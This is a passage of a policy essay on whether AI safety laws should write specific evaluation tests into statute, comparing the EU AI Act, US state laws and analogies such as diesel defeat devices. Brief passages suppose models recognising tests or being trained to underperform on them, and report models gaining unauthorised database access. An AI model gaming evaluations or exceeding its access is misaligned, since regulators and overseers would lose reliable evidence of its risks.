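Europe's limits on car emissions failed in a similar way. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, reported that the modern diesel cars it had studied emitted on average about seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, though the models had passed the official laboratory test. Much of the gap arose because manufacturers designed cars around a gentle, predictable test. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had gone further and installed software in about 11 million cars to detect the test and reduce emissions while it lasted.

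The EU responded by adding a road test for new car models from 2017. It could do this because engineers can attach an instrument to an exhaust pipe and measure emissions in traffic. Nobody can measure an AI model's contribution to the risk of a catastrophic attack in the same way, so if an AI test's results diverged from actual risk as far as the European test's results had from road emissions, the gap might go unnoticed for longer.

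### Would an open-ended duty be any better?

Most of these weaknesses come from the tests themselves, not from naming one in law. A developer that must test "to the state of the art" will probably run the same benchmarks, with the same small samples and doubtful validity. El Filali and Bedar observe that the EU AI Act leaves providers to choose among methods that experts still dispute.

Letting developers choose their own tests can make false precision worse, because tests with the same safety label often rank models differently. A developer could run six and publish only the most flattering result. A law that names one test and requires developers to report every run would prevent this. False precision is therefore a poor argument for leaving testing entirely to developers.

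One advantage of an open-ended duty is that a developer can't rely solely on a test it knows to be misleading. If its engineers find that a model can't complete the standard hacking tasks but breaks into real systems, "adequate" testing has to account for those break-ins. If the law required only a passing score on the standard tasks, the developer would have complied and could release the model.

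Defenders of named tests can also say that a common number, even a flawed one, is easier to challenge. In the cigarette test, for example, Brown & Williamson's Barclay brand scored only 1 milligram of tar. Rival companies complained that the reading was too low because smokers' lips squashed air channels in the unusual filter that stayed open in the machine. The FTC agreed and withdrew the rating in 1983. Researchers likewise exposed excess emissions from Europe's diesel cars by comparing them with an official limit. If every manufacturer had written its own test, critics would have had to challenge each one separately.

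But rivals complained about Barclay because it gained an unfair advantage over them. They had no reason to complain about ventilation holes, which improved nearly everyone's results, and the test stayed in use for another 25 years. A standard test also ranks products fairly only if its error is similar for each one. If a hacking test understates every model's ability by a third, the most capable model still ranks first, but if one model recognises the test and another doesn't, the ranking is wrong as well as the scores.

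The best defence is to treat the named test as a minimum. A model that fails has shown a dangerous ability, while a model that passes has shown very little. An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones:

| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
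|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 70 | 30 |
| 900 harmless models | 45 | 855 |

Of the 115 models that fail, 61 per cent are dangerous, so a regulator has good grounds to stop them and investigate. Of the 885 that pass, 3.4 per cent are dangerous, compared with 10 per cent of all the models tested. A pass is therefore evidence of lower risk, but 3.4 per cent would still be alarming if the danger were mass deaths.

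Now suppose developers have spent a year training their models to do badly on the test, and it detects only 20 per cent of the dangerous models. Then 80 dangerous models pass, making up 8.6 per cent of all the models that pass. A pass is now almost worthless as evidence of safety, although the test, the pass mark and the scores look as precise as before.

A named test remains a minimum only if people also treat it as one. The FTC's disclaimers didn't stop smokers from trusting the tar figures, and an American jury may count compliance with a safety law as evidence that a company took care. A legislature could state in the act that passing the test is not evidence of safety. Developers would then have less reason to want a named test, because many hope that passing it will protect them.

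## Can a law give certainty without writing the test into statute?

A law can largely provide certainty without specifying the test if it leaves that choice to a standards body, a regulator or a licensed assessor, and lets companies rely on what that body writes. The main difficulty is getting the detail written in time. The EU relied on technical standards to explain its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the standards were late and the legislature postponed the rules. In the United States, most similar arrangements are too new to judge or never took effect.

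### How specific should a testing duty be?

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the fullest argument on this question. They think policymakers should choose a level of detail separately for each duty, and at each of three levels: legislation, regulation by an agency, and voluntary standards. Four questions limit how specific a duty should be:

- How well do experts understand the risk?
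- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do companies' incentives already match the law's aim?

Another four help to decide who should write the detail:

- Who has the expertise and information?
- How often will the detail need updating, and how hard is that?
- Whose incentives match the law's aim?
- Can the body that delegates the work oversee the body that does it?

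For AI evaluations, they conclude that the duty should stay abstract for now at all three levels, even in technical standards. They describe evaluation as more art than science, and elicitation as especially hard to prescribe. The best way to bring out a model's abilities differs between models, and the developer usually knows its own model best. A slightly more specific law could still list the types of capability to test, require outside testers and make the results count in release decisions.

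Duties to report information can already be quite specific, even where other duties stay vague, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. So a law could leave the choice of test open and still specify exactly what a developer must disclose about the test.

The answers to some of the eight questions don't clearly favor either specific or general rules. If companies' incentives are poor, a legislature might want specific rules because it can't trust companies to interpret general ones, or general rules because companies will game specific ones. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and note that a long list of technical rules can be harder to follow than a simple principle.

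They expect AI regulation to become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise, but in their own example, nuclear power, regulation became less specific. American regulators began with detailed rules for reactors and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing the Three Mile Island accident.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

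The recommendation rests on seven assumptions from 2024, and some have aged better than others:

| Assumption | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change fast | Still true overall, but less so for cyberattacks |
| Many safety practices are new | Still true of pass marks, less so of testing methods |
| Frontier developers are best placed to improve safety practices | True of elicitation, but outside groups now write many of the tests |
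| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | True of most enforcers, less so of the British and American testing institutes |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | True of large companies, doubtful for smaller ones covered by EU law |

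The case for abstract rules has weakened most for cyberattacks. Singer and colleagues point out in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Regulators can therefore compare test results with real incidents, which they can't do for engineered pathogens. Britain's AI Security Institute has also shown that a government body can build a demanding cyber test. But the institute's set-up error, and the large effect of set-ups on ARC-AGI-3 scores, suggest that Schuett and colleagues were right to worry about elicitation.

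New York City's regulator missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in the same companies' hiring audits. This casts doubt on the assumption that regulators are better at judging than at writing rules. An enforcer that misses defects in a fixed calculation will probably also struggle to judge a developer's own test plan.

Large developers can afford legal uncertainty, but it won't necessarily lead them to test the right amount. A rich company may still test too little if the penalty is small. Schuett and colleagues also accept that more detailed rules might be better if adequate safety measures exist, if people outside the frontier companies can improve them, and if legal certainty is a key aim. Outsiders have begun to meet the second condition, but nobody has yet shown which pass mark would keep the risk of a serious cyberattack acceptably low.

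### Standards that companies can rely on

The EU mainly uses the presumption of conformity, a rule that treats a company as compliant if it follows a recognised technical standard, unless the contrary is shown. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach, for example, "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to turn such requirements into standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials then check the substance of each standard against the Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, which triggers the presumption. A company may use another method but must show that the method meets the law's requirements.

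If the standard names a test, a company gets most of the certainty that a statute could give, and the standards bodies can revise the test without new legislation.

The system has produced at least one usable standard. EN 18286, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It should help small companies, because setting up a quality management system was by far the largest item in the Commission's cost study. But it covers how a company organises its work, and doesn't specify how accurate a product such as software for ranking job applicants must be.

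A standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems is further behind. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. The draft gives criteria for deciding whether a security measure adequately meets its objective, so some judgement will still be needed after publication.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. When the standards bodies missed it, the Commission set a new deadline of August 2026, the same month most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the standards bodies had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to adapt.

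In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to speed up late standards. A standard could skip the formal vote if national members supported it at the earlier consultation stage, and the committee would deal with their comments in the next version. Companies would get a text sooner, but the committee would already expect to revise it.

A month later the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with latest start dates in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, a delay of 12 months.

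Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the text was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. That was six days before the duties for hiring software would have begun.

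In the preamble, the legislators blamed the late standards and guidance and the member states' delay in setting up enforcement authorities. They wrote that these delays had already made compliance more burdensome than expected and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. This is official support for the claim that missing detail is expensive, although the preamble gives no figure and the late standards were only part of the problem.

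Supporters and opponents of the postponement both appealed to legal certainty. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said that the law would provide "greater legal certainty". Civil society groups had argued that reopening a law so soon after passing it made the rules less predictable and penalised companies that had prepared on time. Both were partly right, because the delay spared companies from guessing in August 2026 what "appropriate" meant, but also showed them that a deadline in the AI Act might move.

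In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the EU only gained time by postponing the high-risk rules. Raposo mainly objects that the rules demand too much, which better standards would not fix. But the point about time is fair, because if the remaining standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless the EU postpones the rules once more. The Commission could instead write its own "common specifications", which also bring a presumption of conformity.

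The Commission's original plan would have avoided this by delaying the duties until the detail was ready, or until the final dates at the latest. But companies with employees on the standards committee would then have had a reason to work slowly. It might be better to let the regulator issue a temporary test if the committee misses its deadline.

None of this postponed the testing duty for general-purpose models in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. No harmonised standard for those models exists yet, so developers have the Code of Practice instead.

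### What the Code of Practice offers

The Code is weaker than a harmonised standard. The legislators stated in the omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. A developer can still use a code to demonstrate compliance if the EU has assessed the code as adequate, but the law doesn't presume that following it is sufficient.

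Even so, most leading Western developers signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. The Code was intended to make the law clearer, but Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained in July 2025 that it introduced "legal uncertainties" and went beyond the Act.

The Code gives companies a shared description of what the AI Office will look for, and its drafters could finish it much faster than a committee could finish a standard. But signatories still choose their own tests and risk tiers, so they have more certainty about procedure than about whether a particular evaluation is good enough.

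### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company from liability, wholly or in part, if it has taken specified steps. Some American laws do this through an affirmative defence, which the company must raise and prove. Texas and Colorado wrote defences that refer to work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose AI Risk Management Framework sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks.

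Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing. It also has a defence if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The law therefore gives companies a reason to look for problems without specifying which test to run.

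Colorado's 2024 act required more of a company using this defence. The company had to discover and fix the violation, and also comply with the NIST framework, an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had chosen. The state repealed the act before it took effect, so nobody used the defence.

Organisations using NIST's framework are encouraged to choose suitable measures and document them. The framework has no compulsory test or pass mark, so two careful companies could choose quite different measures. If a law gives a defence to a company that "substantially complies" with such a framework, the company has a useful document to work from, but it may still have to argue in court about whether it followed the document closely enough.

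No court appears to have interpreted the Texas defence yet, and few developers may ever need it. Most of the act's prohibitions cover AI developed or used with harmful intent, such as to encourage suicide, so a developer would seldom break them just by testing a model badly. The Texas act is therefore poor evidence of how a safe harbour would affect testing for catastrophic risks.

A safe harbour tied to one named test would be much clearer, but developers would have a strong reason to optimise for the test. A legislature could reduce this problem by withholding the protection from a company that knew of a danger the test missed.

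### Guidance and sandboxes

A regulator's guidance can make a broad statute specific. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that unjustifiably disadvantage people by race or sex, but it doesn't explain how to measure this. Federal agencies issued guidelines on this in 1978. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, they covered how to compare groups' pass rates, what gap should cause concern and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance.

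Employers have used the guidelines for nearly fifty years, so guidance can provide lasting certainty without a test in the statute. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute, but it stays current only if agencies revise it. The agencies wrote these guidelines for pencil-and-paper aptitude tests and have never produced an equivalent for machine learning.

The EU has promised more guidance on high-risk AI, including advice by August 2027 on how makers of regulated products can reduce the burden of complying with overlapping laws.

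The AI Act also relies on regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for breaches in the sandbox, though it remains liable for harm to others. The company also receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. Sandboxes are particularly useful to small companies, which can ask an official about their own product instead of paying a lawyer to interpret the Act.

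National authorities originally had until August 2026 to set up their sandboxes, and the omnibus gave them another year. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, start-ups that join it will have at most four months before the duties for hiring software begin. Sandboxes are also hard to scale because each company needs an official's time.

### Auditors and licensed assessors

An independent audit gives certainty only if the auditor has something definite to check. In Illinois, the auditor will mostly check whether a developer followed its own plan, so a favourable report won't show that the promised tests were adequate.

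Licensed private regulators could have more freedom to choose tests. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for "regulatory markets", in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services. In Hadfield's earlier work, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and AI developers must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulator chooses the tests and can change them quickly, and the developer knows whose approval it needs.

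Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government confidentially which tests they had run and what they knew about the model's risks, but they would not have to run any particular test. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so the government could halt a dangerous model's deployment by suspending its registration. This would give developers a clear duty to disclose while leaving testing methods open, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

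California's SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have created something like a regulatory market. Under an early version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year, so it provides no evidence about how assessors would behave.

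The obvious danger is that developers will choose lenient assessors. Suppose an assessor earns $300,000 a year from a client and would lose that client for five years by refusing a certificate. Refusal costs it $1.5 million. To make honesty pay, the expected penalty for a careless certificate must be larger:

p × F > $1.5 million

where p is the chance that someone discovers the carelessness and F is the penalty. If p is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $15 million. If carelessness comes to light only after a catastrophe, p might be one in a thousand, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion, which would bankrupt most assessors. Random retesting by the government would raise p, and looks more practical than enormous fines.

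Europe already uses licensed assessors for medical devices, and they have sometimes failed badly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality management system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that the certifier had no general duty to examine the implants or visit unannounced, although it had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required surprise inspections. An assessor who read only an AI company's documents could miss a dangerous model in the same way.

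### Letting a federal body choose the tests

The federal government could also choose the tests itself. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request before deploying any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that deployed one without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

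The bill names no test and sets no pass mark. The department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, would design the tests and could keep some of them classified. Officials could replace a test that had stopped working without amending the law, and developers couldn't train their models on classified questions. But developers would have less notice of what the tests involved, and outsiders couldn't check whether the classified tests were any good.

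The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. An earlier attempt, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, directed NIST to write guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An agency's choice of tests can therefore disappear with a change of president, even if companies have built their testing around it, though this is less likely if Congress has created the programme by statute.

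### A minimum test beside a general duty

American car safety law combines named tests with a broader duty. A manufacturer must certify that each model meets federal standards, which include crash tests at set speeds. It must also recall any vehicle with a safety defect, even if the vehicle meets those standards. Congress provided that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, although the Supreme Court has held that a standard can displace some state claims.

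The recall duty mattered for Takata's airbags. Some of its inflators contained a chemical that deteriorated over years of heat and humidity, and they could then explode and spray metal at the driver. A crash test of a new car would not have revealed this. Because the law also covered defects in general, American regulators could require the recall of about 67 million inflators.

Car makers know exactly which crash tests they must pass but not every defect that might force a recall, so they have only partial certainty. A similar AI law would give developers much the same certainty, except that they could not recall a model once its weights were public.

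### One cyber-testing duty, drafted three ways

The choices are easier to compare in the form of invented clauses.

A general duty could read, "Before release, a developer shall test each frontier model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, by methods adequate to show what a skilled attacker could achieve with it."

A statute that includes the test could read, "A developer shall not release a frontier model that breaks into more than 8 of the 40 networks in Cyber Test A under the conditions in Annex 1."

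**A duty with a listed test.** This version begins with the general duty and adds four rules:

1. "The developer shall run every test on the regulator's list, under the listed conditions, and report every run."
2. "If the model scores above the listed level, the developer shall not release it until the regulator has accepted its safeguards."
3. "A test leaves the list after 12 months unless the regulator renews it."
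4. "A score at or below the listed level does not by itself show that the developer has met the general duty."

| | General duty | Test in the statute | Duty with a listed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Poor | Very good | Good for the minimum, poor for the rest |
| Cost to a small developer | High | Low, if the test is cheap | Highest |
| Proof of a breach | Experts argue about adequacy | Logs and scores | Logs and scores for the minimum, experts for the rest |
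| Ease of revision | No revision needed | Needs a new statute | The regulator can act alone |
| Fit to risk | Depends on the developer and the court | Gets worse as models and set-ups change | Better, if the regulator keeps up |

The listed test looks like a sensible compromise, but it can be the most expensive version for a small developer. Suppose running Cyber Test A costs $20,000, legal advice on what "adequate" means costs $150,000 and the developer's own further testing costs $200,000. The statutory test costs $20,000, the general duty $350,000 and the combination $370,000. (The figures are invented, and in practice some of the work would overlap.)

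A legislature could deal with this by adding a presumption for small developers. A company with revenue below a threshold would be presumed to have tested adequately if it ran the listed tests and scored within the limits, unless it had other evidence of danger. Its compliance cost would fall to about $20,000. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, so the public would accept some extra risk to make compliance cheaper.

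The test has an expiry date because regulators can be slow to abandon a measure that has stopped working, as the American limit on computer exports showed. If nobody renews Cyber Test A, the law falls back on the general duty, which is better than a test that everyone knows how to beat. Twelve months may be too short, because an ordinary American rulemaking often takes longer. The statute would have to give the regulator a faster procedure, which would leave developers less time to object to a bad test.

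The rule on high scores also leaves the regulator some judgement. Under the statutory version, a model that breaks into nine networks is banned even if its developer has excellent safeguards. The listed version instead has the regulator examine the model more closely, which suits an imprecise test much better but leaves the developer less certain about when it can release the model.

### Do these devices let companies write their own rules?

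Companies can influence all of these devices, and some of the devices leave most of the writing to companies. Just Security argues that when official standards are missing, a company's own documents become the working definition of compliance. Courts and regulators may then judge the company by rules it wrote. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly warns that industry's role in EU standards and codes could weaken the limits on AI agents.

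The mechanism is plausible, but some of Just Security's examples support it less than they seem to. The article says a proposed Canadian AI law failed because it lacked detail. Critics did make that complaint, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament during a wider political crisis. The article also cites the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. That case shows the danger of having no outside limit on errors, but a government agency wrote the rules there, not a company.

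Courts can also reject the plans companies write, much as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* found the tugboat owners' practice inadequate. But someone has to pay experts to show that a better test was available, and that will be hard to show if every leading developer has published similar plans.

A useful check, suggested by Just Security, is whether a regulator can judge a company "against something other than the provider's own choices". California's frameworks largely fail it because companies write their own. The EU's Code does somewhat better because it sets common requirements for how signatories must test. Harmonised standards pass, although employees of the companies they cover help to write them. A regulator's own list of tests passes most clearly.

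Naming the test in a statute wouldn't necessarily stop companies from influencing it. Legislators would probably borrow a test from the people who know most about testing, many of whom work for developers. For example, companies helped to draft China's 2025 standard, which includes pass marks.

The companies have the expertise but not always the right incentives, so it makes sense to let them propose tests and have somebody else decide which to accept. Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving more of the detail to regulators when industry dominates a standards body. They also note that a regulator can keep control by deciding which standards carry a presumption of conformity, as the Commission does.

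For this to work, outsiders need to know who proposed what. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards organisations develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The regulator also needs staff who can tell whether a test is good or just convenient. Such people are scarce, and companies also want to hire them. Contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's emergency services office. In the omnibus, the EU's legislators called on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but left the number to later budgets.
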